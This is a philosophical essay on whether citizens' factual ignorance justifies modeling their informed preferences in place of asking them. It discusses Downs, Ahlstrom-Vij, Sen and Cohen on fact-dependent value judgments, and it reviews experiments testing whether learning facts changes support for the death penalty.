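# Whether factual ignorance undermines people's authority over value judgments

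## What is the argument that ignorance justifies modeling people instead of asking them?

Public decisions rest partly on facts and partly on value judgments, which are judgments about what is good, right or worth pursuing, or about how much one good should give way to another. For example, whether a carbon tax would lower emissions is a question of fact, but deciding how much income people today should give up for people a century from now requires a value judgment. Most citizens know few of the facts behind their governments' decisions, and philosophers since Plato have asked whether such citizens should have a say. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, and the contemporary philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed giving the vote only to citizens who can demonstrate competence.

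A newer proposal, called modeled participation here, keeps everyone in the electorate. A model estimates what each person would say if they knew the relevant facts, and that estimate counts in the decision in place of what the person actually says. This has an obvious appeal when people agree on an aim but are wrong about how to reach it. It is harder to say whether it has any appeal when they are deciding what to aim for, because that depends on how factual ignorance affects a person's authority to judge questions of value.

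The usual explanation for public ignorance comes from the economist Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). Learning which party would serve them best benefits voters only if their vote decides the election. In a large electorate it almost never does, so the expected benefit is not worth even a little of their time. Rational voters therefore take in the political news they happen to encounter, in the barber's shop or on the car radio, without seeking out more. Downs called this rational ignorance. He made exceptions for people who enjoy being informed, expect a very close race, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. He also recognized that most people would benefit if voters were well informed, even though hardly anyone gains by becoming informed themselves.

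Some scholars reject the explanation that people's political ignorance is rational. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, points out that on this reasoning the rich and the well educated should know as little about politics as anyone else, but they know more. Jeffrey Friedman, writing in Cato Unbound (2013), agrees that people are ignorant but denies that their ignorance is rational. The case for modeling people requires only that they are ignorant, whatever the reason. In the surveys that Christiano cites, between 30 and 60 percent of respondents get basic political questions wrong, though scholars disagree about how much such quizzes show.

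### The argument

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, gives the argument its fullest statement. Reduced to its bones, it runs:

1. Most people lack facts that bear on the decision.
2. Good decisions need those facts.
3. A model can estimate what each person would say if they had the facts.
4. Therefore the estimate should count instead of what the person says.

Ahlstrom-Vij takes his model from the political scientist Scott Althaus. Interviewees state their political preferences, give their age, income, education, religion, party and other background details, and answer a short quiz about politics. A regression then relates preferences to quiz scores among people of otherwise similar background. The modeler raises each person's score to the maximum, keeps everything else about them the same, and calculates the probability that they would now favor each option.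 The average of those probabilities is the informed vote. When Ahlstrom-Vij applied this method to a 2017 survey of 2,194 people in Britain, with six quiz questions, support for remaining in the European Union rose from 49.4 to 54.5 percent. It had been 48.1 percent in the referendum a year earlier.

Christiano disputes how much good decisions depend on informed voters. He argues that people pursue their ends well enough by relying on what others know, as patients rely on doctors and drivers on mechanics. Voters, on his account, need reliable people to take their cues from. Still, simulated elections suggest that ignorance sometimes changes the result. In the studies that Ahlstrom-Vij collects, fully informed voters would have reversed none of six American presidential elections, but probably one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

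Models may not make the estimate as reliably as the referendum figures suggest. The shift toward Remain shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.5 if the model also holds fixed how authoritarian each respondent is, and grows to 6.3 if it leaves out party and union membership. Language models have failed at a harder version of the task. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on the fate of two nuclear reactors. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens learns about an issue and discusses it between surveys. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed, and modeled participation has to predict that change.

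Other systems try only to represent the views a person already holds. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews its user and then deliberates for them while they are away. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has said. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) reports a test of similar agents with 746 people, most of whom still preferred to take part themselves. Both papers cite people's lack of time as a reason to use agents, and the second also cites their lack of technical expertise. Even this more limited task can go wrong. In one Habermolt deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users opened with the same phrase.

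Even if better models overcome all this, the conclusion still needs a reason why an estimate of what people would say should outrank what they do say. Ahlstrom-Vij's reason is that people's informed preferences are their real ones. He imagines a voter who picks an economic policy because it cuts immigration, wrongly believing that immigration harms the economy. On learning the truth, this voter would switch, and would regret the earlier choice more than a stranger's identical one, because they had acted against what they wanted. On his view, counting the estimate would have given them what they preferred all along. Downs came close to the same idea in his 1957 book, where he wrote that the uninformed voter does not learn enough "to discover his true views" (quoted in Cafe Hayek 2017).

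Cardiff University's *How to vote well* offers a gentler version of the method as advice. Voters should vote as they would if fully informed, and they can use a statistical model to estimate how that would be. They still cast the ballot themselves after consulting the estimate, a step that modeled participation removes.

### From elections to the far future

The argument has also been applied beyond elections, to humanity's long-term future. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely advanced AI should act on whatever most people's extrapolated volitions agree on. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the idea with a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. A helpful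 person brings the lemonade, because the friend would have asked for it had they seen inside.

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out what to value before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years.

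Someone who accepts the argument for modeled participation may think that if most people lack the facts, and an AI can work out what they would conclude if they had them, the AI could do the reflecting and report the answer. But *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill calls it reckless to tell an AI to figure out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems supply arguments and leave judgments of right and wrong to people, or at most hand those judgments over very gradually.

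The reasoning behind the shortcut also has a gap, because the evidence of ignorance concerns facts, while the questions in a long reflection are largely about values. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA quotes, describes the task as working out "what is ultimately of value". *For A Deep Reflection* includes a dispute over whether a future with enormous numbers of barely happy minds would be wonderful or terrible. Being unable to name the Speaker of the House doesn't show that a person has poor judgment about that question.

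Rational ignorance cannot extend the argument from facts to values, because Downs assumed that each voter's political tastes were fixed and that ignorance only made it harder to know which vote would serve them. Ahlstrom-Vij does not try to extend it either. He accepts that politics ultimately depends on basic questions of value, above all who deserves what, and that a model that discarded people's commitments on such questions might no longer be a model of those people.

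### Competence and authority

Even if people who lack facts judge values badly, it does not follow that anyone else may judge for them. Competence, the likelihood of judging a question correctly or well, is different from authority, the standing to decide it or to have one's judgment count in deciding it. When a couple hire an architect, the architect knows which walls hold up the roof and what a bigger window will do to the heating bill, and may well have better taste, but the couple still decide whether they would rather have the light or the warmth. If the architect worked out which house they would have asked for had they studied architecture, and built it without showing them the plans, they would have grounds for complaint even if they came to love the house.

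The philosopher David Estlund, in Cato Unbound (2006), calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer authority from competence: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He observes that if knowing best gave people the right to rule, whether Catholics may govern everyone else would depend only on whether Catholics are correct. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only when a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, and he doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who do not would meet that standard.

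Modeled participation escapes part of this criticism because it doesn't put experts in charge; the judgment that counts is supposedly the voter's own. Yet Ahlstrom-Vij would not use a model to decide whom people marry or which careers they take up, because he thinks choices about one's own life deserve more protection than votes, which affect everyone. People also make mistakes about marriage and careers through ignorance, so if informed preferences were all that mattered, the model should make those choices too. Something else must therefore give people authority over their private lives, and it may give them authority in public life as well.

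People can have authority over a value judgment for at least three reasons. Some have it because they judge the matter well, as when a discerning reader is chosen for a literary jury. Some have it because the values are theirs, as when a widow decides what would be a fitting use of her own savings. And people may have it because others owe them an equal say in arrangements they must all live under.

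How factual ignorance affects people's authority over value judgments depends on what that authority rests on. If it rests on judging well, ignorance can defeat it. If it rests on the values being people's own, ignorance matters only when it leads them to mistake what they want, and Ahlstrom-Vij's appeal to real preferences challenges their authority on this point. If it rests on a right to an equal say, it hardly depends on knowledge at all. Christiano defends this last view, arguing that when people disagree deeply, a society publicly treats its members as equals by sharing power equally. He grants that some people think better than others about what a society should aim for, but argues that in a plural society nobody can identify those people without controversy.

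Even accurate predictions of people's choices would not obviously justify modeling people instead of asking them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers an AI that knows exactly which research a community would choose to pursue, and argues that letting the AI choose would still be a mistake, because the choice gets its authority from the community's own deliberation. This argument won't persuade someone who cares only about getting the right answer, since it rests on how the choice is made.

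### What people may be ignorant of

"Ignorance" covers several failings, and the couple with the architect could have all of them. They may not know a relevant fact, for instance that the wall they want gone holds up the roof. They may have all the facts but miss an argument or an implication of their own principle. For example, they may insist on treating their two children equally but not notice that their plan gives one of them half the space of the other. Or they may be ignorant of their own values, and ask for a large dining room because they believe they love company when they actually dread it.

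Political quizzes measure ignorance of fact, and an argument that starts from missing facts justifies, at most, supplying them. Proposals to model people often promise to correct much more. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a separate improvement for each of the three failings, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes the worry behind it as people being "confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent, and self-destructive", where ignorance is one complaint among five. Even a regression on quiz scores may change more than what people know. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, holds that being informed includes habits of thought that a couple of days of briefing cannot supply. If high scorers have those habits, raising everyone's score to the maximum adds the habits along with the information.

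Factual ignorance can undermine people's value judgments only if facts and values are connected, and there are at least three ways they might be. First, a value judgment may rest on a factual belief. Someone who condemns a farming practice only because they believe it hurts the animals would no longer condemn it if they learned that it didn't. Second, the concepts in a question may mix fact and value. For example, nobody can measure whether a policy raised well-being without first taking a view on what well-being is. Third, judging which ends are worth pursuing may be a skill that people acquire partly by learning how the world works, in which case those who know little about the world would tend to lack it.

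## Which value judgments depend on facts?

Someone who learns that a farming practice is painless can stop condemning it and still think that it is wrong to hurt animals. People often leave such general judgments unstated. The economist Pattanaik (2019) points out that even if people in one society are healthier, richer and freer than people in another, it follows that the first society is better only if health, wealth and freedom are good. Everyone may agree that they are, but that is still a value judgment.

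Facts alone therefore never settle a question of value. But many value judgments depend partly on facts, and only those can go wrong because of factual ignorance.

### Basic and non-basic judgments

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment basic for the person who holds it if "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions" would make them give it up, and non-basic otherwise. He returned to the distinction in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

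The same judgment can be basic for one person and non-basic for another. One opponent of the death penalty may object that courts sometimes convict the innocent, and would accept executions if courts never made mistakes. Another may think the state should never kill anyone, however good its courts.

Lovera Nieto (2022), in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics*, explains Sen's warnings about how to apply the definition. A change of wording doesn't make a judgment non-basic. Someone who says that Mary should not eat like a vegetarian, learns that she is a vegan, and then says that she should not eat like a vegan has made the same judgment twice. Similarly, a judgment about what to do on summer days doesn't become non-basic just because its holder would say something different about winter. However, a judgment is non-basic if some fact would change its holder's mind,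 even if that fact is extremely improbable.

A judgment can be non-basic even if there is no danger of facts overturning it, because improbable facts also count in deciding whether it is basic. Many people condemn torture because of the agony it causes and might not mind it if it turned out to be painless, but nobody is going to discover that it is. Ignorance undermines a judgment only if the judgment rests on a false belief or its holder has missed a fact that would have changed it.

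One example is enough to show that a judgment is non-basic. If an opponent of the death penalty says she would accept executions ordered by an infallible court, her opposition is non-basic. Showing that a judgment is basic would require testing it against every conceivable change in the facts, which nobody could finish. According to Lovera Nieto, Sen considered two ways of trying. One is to ask the person whether their judgment is basic, but they have never imagined every possible circumstance either, so their answer proves little. The other is to put imagined facts to them one at a time, but however many fail to change their mind, the next one might.

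This makes it risky to call a dispute purely one of values. The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lovera Nieto quotes, thought that most disagreements about economic policy came from different predictions, and that over differences in basic values "men can ultimately only fight". Sen held that a judgment is beyond factual dispute only if it is basic. Anyone who says that a dispute rests on basic judgments is therefore claiming something they cannot prove, because there may be a fact nobody has yet found that would move one of the sides. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, notes that many economists assumed people can reason about facts and mathematics but not about values, and that Sen opposed this view. The economist Mark Blaug thought that most value judgments on social questions were non-basic. He welcomed this, because people have less divisive ways of settling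 disputes about facts than about values.

More information would not necessarily end any particular dispute. Anyone who claims that it would should be able to say what information is missing. If both sides have heard every fact that either thinks important and neither has changed its mind, they probably differ in values, though nobody can prove it. So calling something a value judgment does not exempt it from correction, but a citizen's poor score on a political quiz does not show that the judgment needs correcting.

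### Cohen's argument that some judgments rest on no facts

Since no test can certify that a judgment is basic, perhaps none are, and every value judgment rests on some factual belief or other. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that this is impossible. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out his three premises, which in plainer words are:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
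2. That explanation involves a further principle, which a person could go on holding even if they stopped believing the fact.
3. If the further principle also rests on a fact, one can ask again why that fact supports it, but the questions soon end at a principle that rests on no fact.

If these premises are true, anyone who thinks a fact supports one of their principles is committed to some principle that no fact supports. Cohen was arguing mainly against the philosopher John Rawls, who held that even the first principles of justice depend on general facts about people and societies.

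For example, suppose a voter, Ruth, wants the government to tax meat. When asked why, she mentions a fact, and when asked why that fact matters, she states a more general judgment. The rest of the table continues this pattern.

| Ruth's judgment | The fact that supports it | If she stopped believing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The government should tax meat. | A tax would reduce the number of animals in factory farms. | She would drop the tax but still want fewer animals in factory farms. |
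| Fewer animals should live in factory farms. | Factory farms cause animals pain. | She would stop objecting to factory farms but still want to spare animals pain. |
| People should spare animals pain. | Pain feels bad to animals and is not just a reflex. | She would stop worrying about animals' pain but still want to spare any creature experiences that feel bad to it. |
| People should spare any creature experiences that feel bad to it. | None | She has no fact to give up. |

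Each judgment is the reason the fact in the row above it matters to Ruth. The effect of a tax on factory farms is a reason to support the tax only for someone who wants fewer animals to live in those farms. A shareholder in a chicken company could accept the same fact and vote against the tax because of it. Ruth would hold the judgment in the last row even if there were no animals.

Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, report two reasons Cohen gave for thinking that such a chain must end. The first is that hardly anyone believes there are infinitely many principles, and the second is that a person who had to give reasons forever would not know why she held her principles. The political theorist Ypi (2012) objects to this part of the argument, and Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, asks why someone could not be content to stop at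 a fact. People do stop at facts in conversation. For example, "Because it hurts them" usually ends the discussion, but only because both speakers already think pain is bad.

People can agree about a policy for different reasons. Suppose that another voter, Omar, supports the meat tax because raising cattle warms the climate. He and Ruth then learn that the tax would mostly lead people to replace beef with chicken. This strengthens Omar's support, because chicken causes much less warming. It turns Ruth against the tax, because it takes many chickens to replace one cow, and most of them would live in factory farms. If Omar and Ruth had similar backgrounds, a model that predicts informed preferences from a person's background, like the one Ahlstrom-Vij uses, would be wrong about at least one of them, because it doesn't include their reasons for supporting the tax.

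### Do the ultimate principles say anything?

Kofman (2012) argues in *How Insensitive* that Cohen's conclusion is only trivially true. Anyone can turn a principle that rests on a fact into one that does not by moving the fact into an if-clause. If Ruth believes that the government should tax meat because a tax would reduce factory farming, she is committed to the principle "If a tax on meat would reduce factory farming, the government should tax meat". She could still believe this principle after learning that the tax wouldn't reduce factory farming. But it just repeats her reason without explaining why factory farming matters. Rawls could satisfy Cohen in the same way, by saying that if human life is as we know it, then his principles of justice apply.

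Kofman accepts that a more general principle can explain why a fact matters. In one of Cohen's examples, people should keep their promises because promises help others to pursue their projects. That fact matters because of a more general principle, that people should help others to pursue their projects. But Kofman objects that Cohen treats such cases and the empty conditionals alike. He also compares Cohen to the tortoise in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, who will not accept any inference until the rule behind it is added as another premise, so the argument never ends. Cohen had already rejected this comparison. In a passage that Bertram quotes, he says that he is asking for the reason a fact supports a principle, not for a rule of inference, and that his questions come to an end.

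Ultimate principles need not be trivial. Bertram gives the example that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern and respect, which many people have denied. Trivial conditionals are not a problem for Cohen either, because, as Johannsen observes in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, his argument would show that every fundamental principle is independent of facts, and non-fundamental principles can be independent of facts too.

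Kofman's objection is harder to answer when people have no general principle to offer. Some philosophers think that our surest moral judgments are about particular cases, for example that harming this baby would be wrong. Bertram notes that Cohen's argument offers little to people who deny that moral judgment consists in applying principles. Someone who judges case by case might say only that taxing meat seems right in a situation like this one. If so, the only judgment she holds regardless of the facts is a long conditional that describes the whole situation. One could not ask for her values first and fill in the facts afterward, because she finds out what she thinks by considering the case with its facts in place.

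### Can they settle a real case?

Rossi accepts that some principles are true, informative and independent of facts, but he objects that they settle too little. Suppose a third voter, Helen, opposes the meat tax because poor households spend a larger share of their income on food, so the tax would burden them most. Ruth agrees that it is bad to make the poor poorer, and Helen agrees that animal suffering is bad. They could also agree about every relevant fact and still disagree about the tax, because neither principle determines how much suffering the tax must prevent to justify a given cost to the poor.

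Cohen admitted that he had no method for deciding this. He believed that there are several ultimate principles, that they conflict, and that "discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate". Rossi thinks this undermines Cohen's claim that such principles govern our judgments about politics. One of Cohen's examples was Britain's Council Tax, which rises in steps with the value of a home. Cohen thought the steps clashed with the principle that the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens. Rossi replies that Cohen reached this judgment through his intuitions about particular cases rather than by deducing it from the principle, and asks what purpose the principle then serves.

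Cohen answered by separating justice from what he called rules of regulation, the practical rules that a society adopts after considering the facts and all its other values. He thought philosophers should want to know what justice is even if knowing made no practical difference. Rossi responds that someone who cannot tell which of two arrangements is more just still does not know what to think about either.

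That is a serious problem for a theory of justice. It shows how little anyone could decide with principles alone, but not that the principles depend on facts. Sen had similarly distinguished "compulsive" judgments, which settle a choice by themselves, from judgments that settle it only if nothing else the person values counts against it. Lovera Nieto gives Sen's example of someone who believes in both honesty and faithfulness. If the two can conflict, they cannot both be basic and compulsive, because one will sometimes have to give way. Kofman finds the same limits, unstated, in ordinary principles. "Keep your promises" means something like "Keep your promises unless someone forced or tricked you into making them, or keeping them would do serious harm." A judgment that no fact could overturn may therefore decide very little until the facts are known. Ruth and Helen cannot sensibly weigh animal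 suffering against the cost to the poor without some idea of whether the tax would spare a thousand animals or a billion, and whether it would cost a poor family a few dollars a year or a few hundred.

A related difficulty is that, if people ought to do only what they can do, learning that something is impossible seems able to refute the principle that they ought to do it. Rossi reports Cohen's reply that someone who gives up a principle only for that reason still believes people should do the thing if they can. *Political realism and fact-sensitivity* objects more broadly that the political principles we are prepared to endorse depend on factual judgments about how they would apply in politics. For example, a believer in strict equality of income might abandon it on learning that it would take a police state to enforce. Cohen could say that she must already have cared about freedom, and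 only learned that the two values conflict. Even so, she did not know how much equality she was willing to give up for freedom until she learned how much freedom would be lost by enforcing equality.

### Could the chain end in a method?

Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the chain of justification ends at a principle that rests on no fact, but they argue that this principle could be about how to justify other principles rather than about what to do. Constructivists such as Rawls hold that principles of justice are valid because a suitable procedure would select them. If asked why anyone should trust the procedure, a constructivist could answer that nobody has proved or disproved that independent moral truths exist, and that a theory should not start from premises that go beyond what anyone can claim to know. The last principle in this chain is a rule of good reasoning and does not directly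 tell anyone how to act.

Cohen had anticipated this argument and replied that "procedure is not ultimate". Rawls's procedure treats people as free and equal, which Cohen took to be a moral commitment in its own right. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that intellectual modesty can justify this commitment. If nobody can show that their moral views are correct, imposing them on others would be irrational, so people must look for principles that everyone could accept.

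Modesty alone does not establish this. A king can admit that he may be wrong about justice and keep ruling without contradicting himself. He does something wrong only if he owes his subjects a justification they could accept, and the claim that he owes them one is a moral claim. Ronzoni and Valentini say that they have only sketched how a method could lead to principles of action. But the outcome of this dispute makes little difference to how ignorance affects value judgments, because even if the chain does end in a rule against relying on what nobody can know, learning more about taxes or farming will not overturn that rule.

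### What the argument leaves open

Cohen's argument is about what people's judgments commit them to, which they may not be able to state. Kofman reports that Cohen compared this to knowing that a switch turns on the light without knowing anything about electricity. Similarly, someone can know that it is wrong to hurt their friends without knowing why. One of Cohen's reasons for thinking that the chain ends assumes a person who clearly grasps their principles and their reasons for holding them, which few voters do. Ruth may never have thought about the principle at the end of her chain, and may want to take it back when someone applies it to wasps.

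People also form their principles by learning about the world, as Cohen accepted. Someone who has never wondered how meat is produced may have no view about how much animal suffering matters until they visit a slaughterhouse. What they learn there does not prove that animal suffering matters, but without it they might never have considered the question. Factual ignorance can therefore keep people from forming even a principle that no fact could overturn.

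People also don't always know which facts their judgments rest on. A man who says he opposes the meat tax because it would hurt the poor may still oppose it after the government promises to refund every poor household. Perhaps he just wants meat to stay cheap. We can't tell by logic whether his judgment depends on the reason he gives, but we might be able to tell with an experiment that changes what people believe.

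Factual ignorance is most likely to upset judgments about particular policies, because they rest on every fact in the reasoning behind them. Ruth's view of the tax would change if she were wrong about how shoppers respond to prices, what happens in factory farms, or what animals feel. Her view that people should spare animals pain depends only on the last of these facts. If her reasons end where she thinks they do, no factual mistake could upset her view that people should spare any creature experiences that feel bad to it. The same is true of her judgment about how much suffering to accept to save a poor family a given sum, if that judgment is also basic, though she will apply it badly if she has the amounts wrong. Either judgment could still be wrong. Someone who thinks that only his compatriots' suffering matters may have all his facts right, and if his view is basic, no information will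 change it.

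## Do people change their value judgments when they learn the facts?

Researchers can test whether a judgment depends on a fact by changing what people believe about the fact and then asking for the judgment again. Criminologists have published about thirty such studies on the death penalty, because a US Supreme Court justice once predicted the result.

### Marshall's prediction

The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and courts have sometimes asked whether a punishment shocks the conscience of the people. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), which struck down the country's death penalty laws, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that opinion polls could not answer this question. He wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty, and that what mattered was whether they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if fully informed. He was sure that the average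 citizen would. Like modeled participation, his argument relied on a prediction of what informed people would think, but he used his own judgment instead of statistics to make it.

Marshall listed facts that he thought would convince almost anyone that the death penalty was unwise: it deters murder no better than life imprisonment, executing a prisoner costs more than keeping him for life, and most convicted murderers behave well in prison and after their release. He saw that it would be harder to convince people that the death penalty was immoral, because they might want retribution, which means punishing murderers because they deserve it, whether or not it does any good. Someone who wants retribution can accept all these facts and still want executions.

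Marshall replied that Americans would never knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". For anyone who still hesitated, he added that some of the people executed had been innocent, and that the death penalty fell mostly on the poor and minorities. Of the 455 people executed for rape since 1930, 405 were Black.

But whether retribution is purposeless is itself a question of value, and Marshall did not leave it to the informed public. By 1976, when the Court approved new death penalty laws in *Gregg v. Georgia*, 35 states had passed such laws. In his dissent, Marshall admitted that these laws were evidence of what Americans found acceptable, though not of what they would accept if they knew more. He also argued that killing someone merely because he deserves it denies his dignity, even if the community demands it. He would therefore have rejected retribution even if informed citizens had wanted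 it.

Researchers later drew three hypotheses from Marshall's opinion in *Furman*: Americans know little about the death penalty, learning about it turns them against it, and people who support it as retribution don't change their minds. Marshall never stated the third, since he raised retribution as a problem and then argued that it wasn't one. But the third is the most useful here because it predicts whose support is basic, in Sen's sense that no fact would change it.

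### Testing it on students

*Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) reviews the early tests. In a study published in 1976, Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, a short essay on either the death penalty's failings or another subject. Marshall cited the results in his *Gregg* dissent as confirmation that informed opinion would be different. He had predicted that most informed people would oppose the death penalty. Support fell among those who read about it, but most of them still did not oppose it.

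Nobody becomes fully informed by reading one essay, so other researchers taught whole courses. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, compared 190 students who took a class on the death penalty at a university in Alabama with 82 who took other classes. The class met two hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks, and covered deterrence, cost, discrimination, religion, retribution and wrongful convictions. Support for the death penalty fell modestly among the students who took it, and most still favored the death penalty at the end. The researchers also scored some of these students on their agreement with eight statements favoring retribution. Support fell significantly among the low scorers and hardly at all among the high scorers. Sarat and Vidmar had found a similar pattern.

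This difference did not appear in later studies, including *Can Information Change Public Opinion?* (Cochran and Chamlin, 2005), *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes* (Cox, 2010), and *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014).

| Test | Participants | What they received | Change in support | Did retributivists change less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
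| Bohm and colleagues | 272 students, not randomly assigned | 40 hours of classes | Modest fall | Yes |
| Cochran and Chamlin | 70 students, no control group | 42 hours of classes | Some fall | No |
| Cox | 362 students, randomly assigned | A short text on one of five problems with the death penalty, or on all five | Significant in two of the six groups | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Students in a death penalty class and in another class | A semester of classes | None | No, because nobody changed |

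Lee and colleagues found that strong retributivists kept their opinions after the class, as the hypothesis about retribution predicts, but students who cared little about retribution kept theirs too. Retribution therefore cannot explain why the class had no effect. The researchers also found that the class had not made students any less retributive. That result bears most directly on judgments about ends, because it concerns the value itself and not just the policy. But it comes from one set of students, and a class that didn't change their view of the policy was unlikely to change the value behind it.

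Some people say in advance that a fact would make no difference to them. In a study published in 1983, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked 500 Californians about the death penalty, and most said they would keep their opinion even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. People may cite deterrence in support of their view without holding the view because of it. Other supporters seem to want something that could be achieved without execution. In a 1995 study that Clarke and colleagues describe, fewer students supported the death penalty when the alternative was a guaranteed life sentence without parole. If those students mainly wanted to keep murderers off the streets, they could change their minds about executions without changing their values.

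### Why the tests conflict

Part of the explanation is how researchers ran the tests. Students usually chose to take the death penalty class, so they may have differed from the control group before it began. Cox also points out that in several early studies the instructor told students at the start that he opposed the death penalty. He tried to present both sides, but students who moved toward his opinion may have been learning from the evidence or trying to please the person who graded the exam. In another study, students had to declare their position in front of the class at each meeting, and few changed it, possibly because they would have been embarrassed to.

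The courses also taught more than facts. They covered religious arguments and the case for and against retribution, and students discussed what they read. The largest change in the early studies came from a test on 39 Canadian students, who read a long essay and further material in the library and then met in discussion groups. About half supported the death penalty at first, and by the end 71 percent opposed it. Some may have learned that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, but others may have heard a new argument against retribution, and being unaware of an argument is a different kind of ignorance from lacking a fact.

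In other cases, students were taught the facts but did not come to believe all of them. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, gave 122 students a quiz before and after a semester-long course. Their average score rose from 49 to 64 percent, so they were still wrong or unsure on about a third of the questions. Cox describes a study in which students heard the evidence against deterrence but believed in deterrence as much as before. These students can't show whether support for the death penalty depends on a belief in deterrence, because that belief did not change.

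People may even adjust their factual beliefs to suit their value judgments. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty evidence both for and against deterrence, and each side became more convinced that it had been right. Oliphant and Cerda's national survey of 3,554 adults, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026), is consistent with this. It showed wide gaps between the parties over whether the death penalty is morally justified and whether it deters serious crime. Deterrence is a question of fact, and party affiliation is not evidence about it, so some of these people probably chose their factual belief to fit their moral view, or took both from their party.

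The choice of facts may also affect the results. Almost all the researchers gave people information against the death penalty and tested whether supporters would change their minds. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010) gave some of their 187 undergraduates only information in favor of the death penalty and others only information against it. Students who had opposed the death penalty became less opposed, while those who had favored it did not change significantly. Someone who knew only this study might conclude that people opposed executions out of ignorance.

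Marshall faced the same difficulty. Shortly after *Furman*, the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution might have saved eight lives. In *Gregg*, Marshall answered that the estimate lost all support without the last five years of data, which was a good reason to distrust it. But a judge who rules on what fully informed citizens would think has to decide which studies they would believe, and citizens who disagree with the ruling may believe different ones.

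Finally, the changes did not always last. When Bohm and other colleagues wrote to former students two and three years after the class, the students' opinions had returned almost to where they began, and a survey at about ten years found no lasting change either. Cox suggests that the students may have forgotten what they learned, stopped believing it, or been influenced by some later event. If their opinions depended on the facts, we would expect students who forgot the facts to return to their old opinions. But if they remembered the facts and still believed them, something else must have changed their opinions in the first place, perhaps the instructor or their classmates.

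Over a longer period, American opinion on the death penalty has changed more than most of these students' opinions did. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) reports that support in Gallup's polls fell from 80 percent in 1994 to 52 percent in October 2025. New information may be part of the reason, since courts exonerated many death row prisoners in those years and newspapers reported it. But fewer than half of adults under 55 now support the death penalty, so some of the fall may have happened because younger people replaced older ones, not because anyone learned new facts.

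### Innocent people on death row

Clarke and colleagues doubt that retributivists are as immune to facts as researchers have assumed. Retributivists want to execute murderers because they think murderers deserve it, so evidence that executions don't deter murder gives them no reason to reconsider. Evidence that courts condemn innocent people does give them a reason, because innocent people don't deserve to be executed.

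To test this, the researchers randomly gave criminal justice students at a Midwestern university one of three essays that took about ten minutes to read. Among the 107 who read about wrongful convictions, support for the death penalty fell from 55 to 46 percent. Among the 103 who read a general essay about why societies punish criminals, it stayed at 65 percent. The remaining 110 read that there is little evidence that the death penalty deters crime, and the researchers concluded that this essay had little or no effect.

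Their own averages suggest otherwise. On a scale from 1 (strongest support) to 7 (strongest opposition), students who read about deterrence moved from 3.16 to 3.54, those who read about wrongful convictions moved from 3.53 to 4.07, and the control group moved from 3.36 to 3.42. The deterrence essay moved its readers about 70 percent as far as the one about wrongful convictions did. It looked ineffective because its readers did not differ significantly from the control group either before or after reading. But they started out slightly more in favor of the death penalty than the control group and ended up slightly less in favor, so their change relative to that group was the sum of the two differences. The researchers did not analyze which students were retributivists, so the experiment cannot show whether retributivists were among those who moved.

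In later studies, learning about wrongful convictions had less effect. Cox found no significant change among students who read about them, but did find one among students who read about the death penalty's cost or its bias against the poor. Harmon and colleagues studied a course that included a whole unit on wrongful convictions. Students who knew more about that subject were not significantly more opposed to the death penalty, but those who knew about its cost or its failure to deter murder were. The study had no control group, and opponents may have found it easier to remember facts that supported their view. Overall, opposition rose by only about 2 points on a scale from 11 to 55, and the students were no less willing to witness or carry out an execution.

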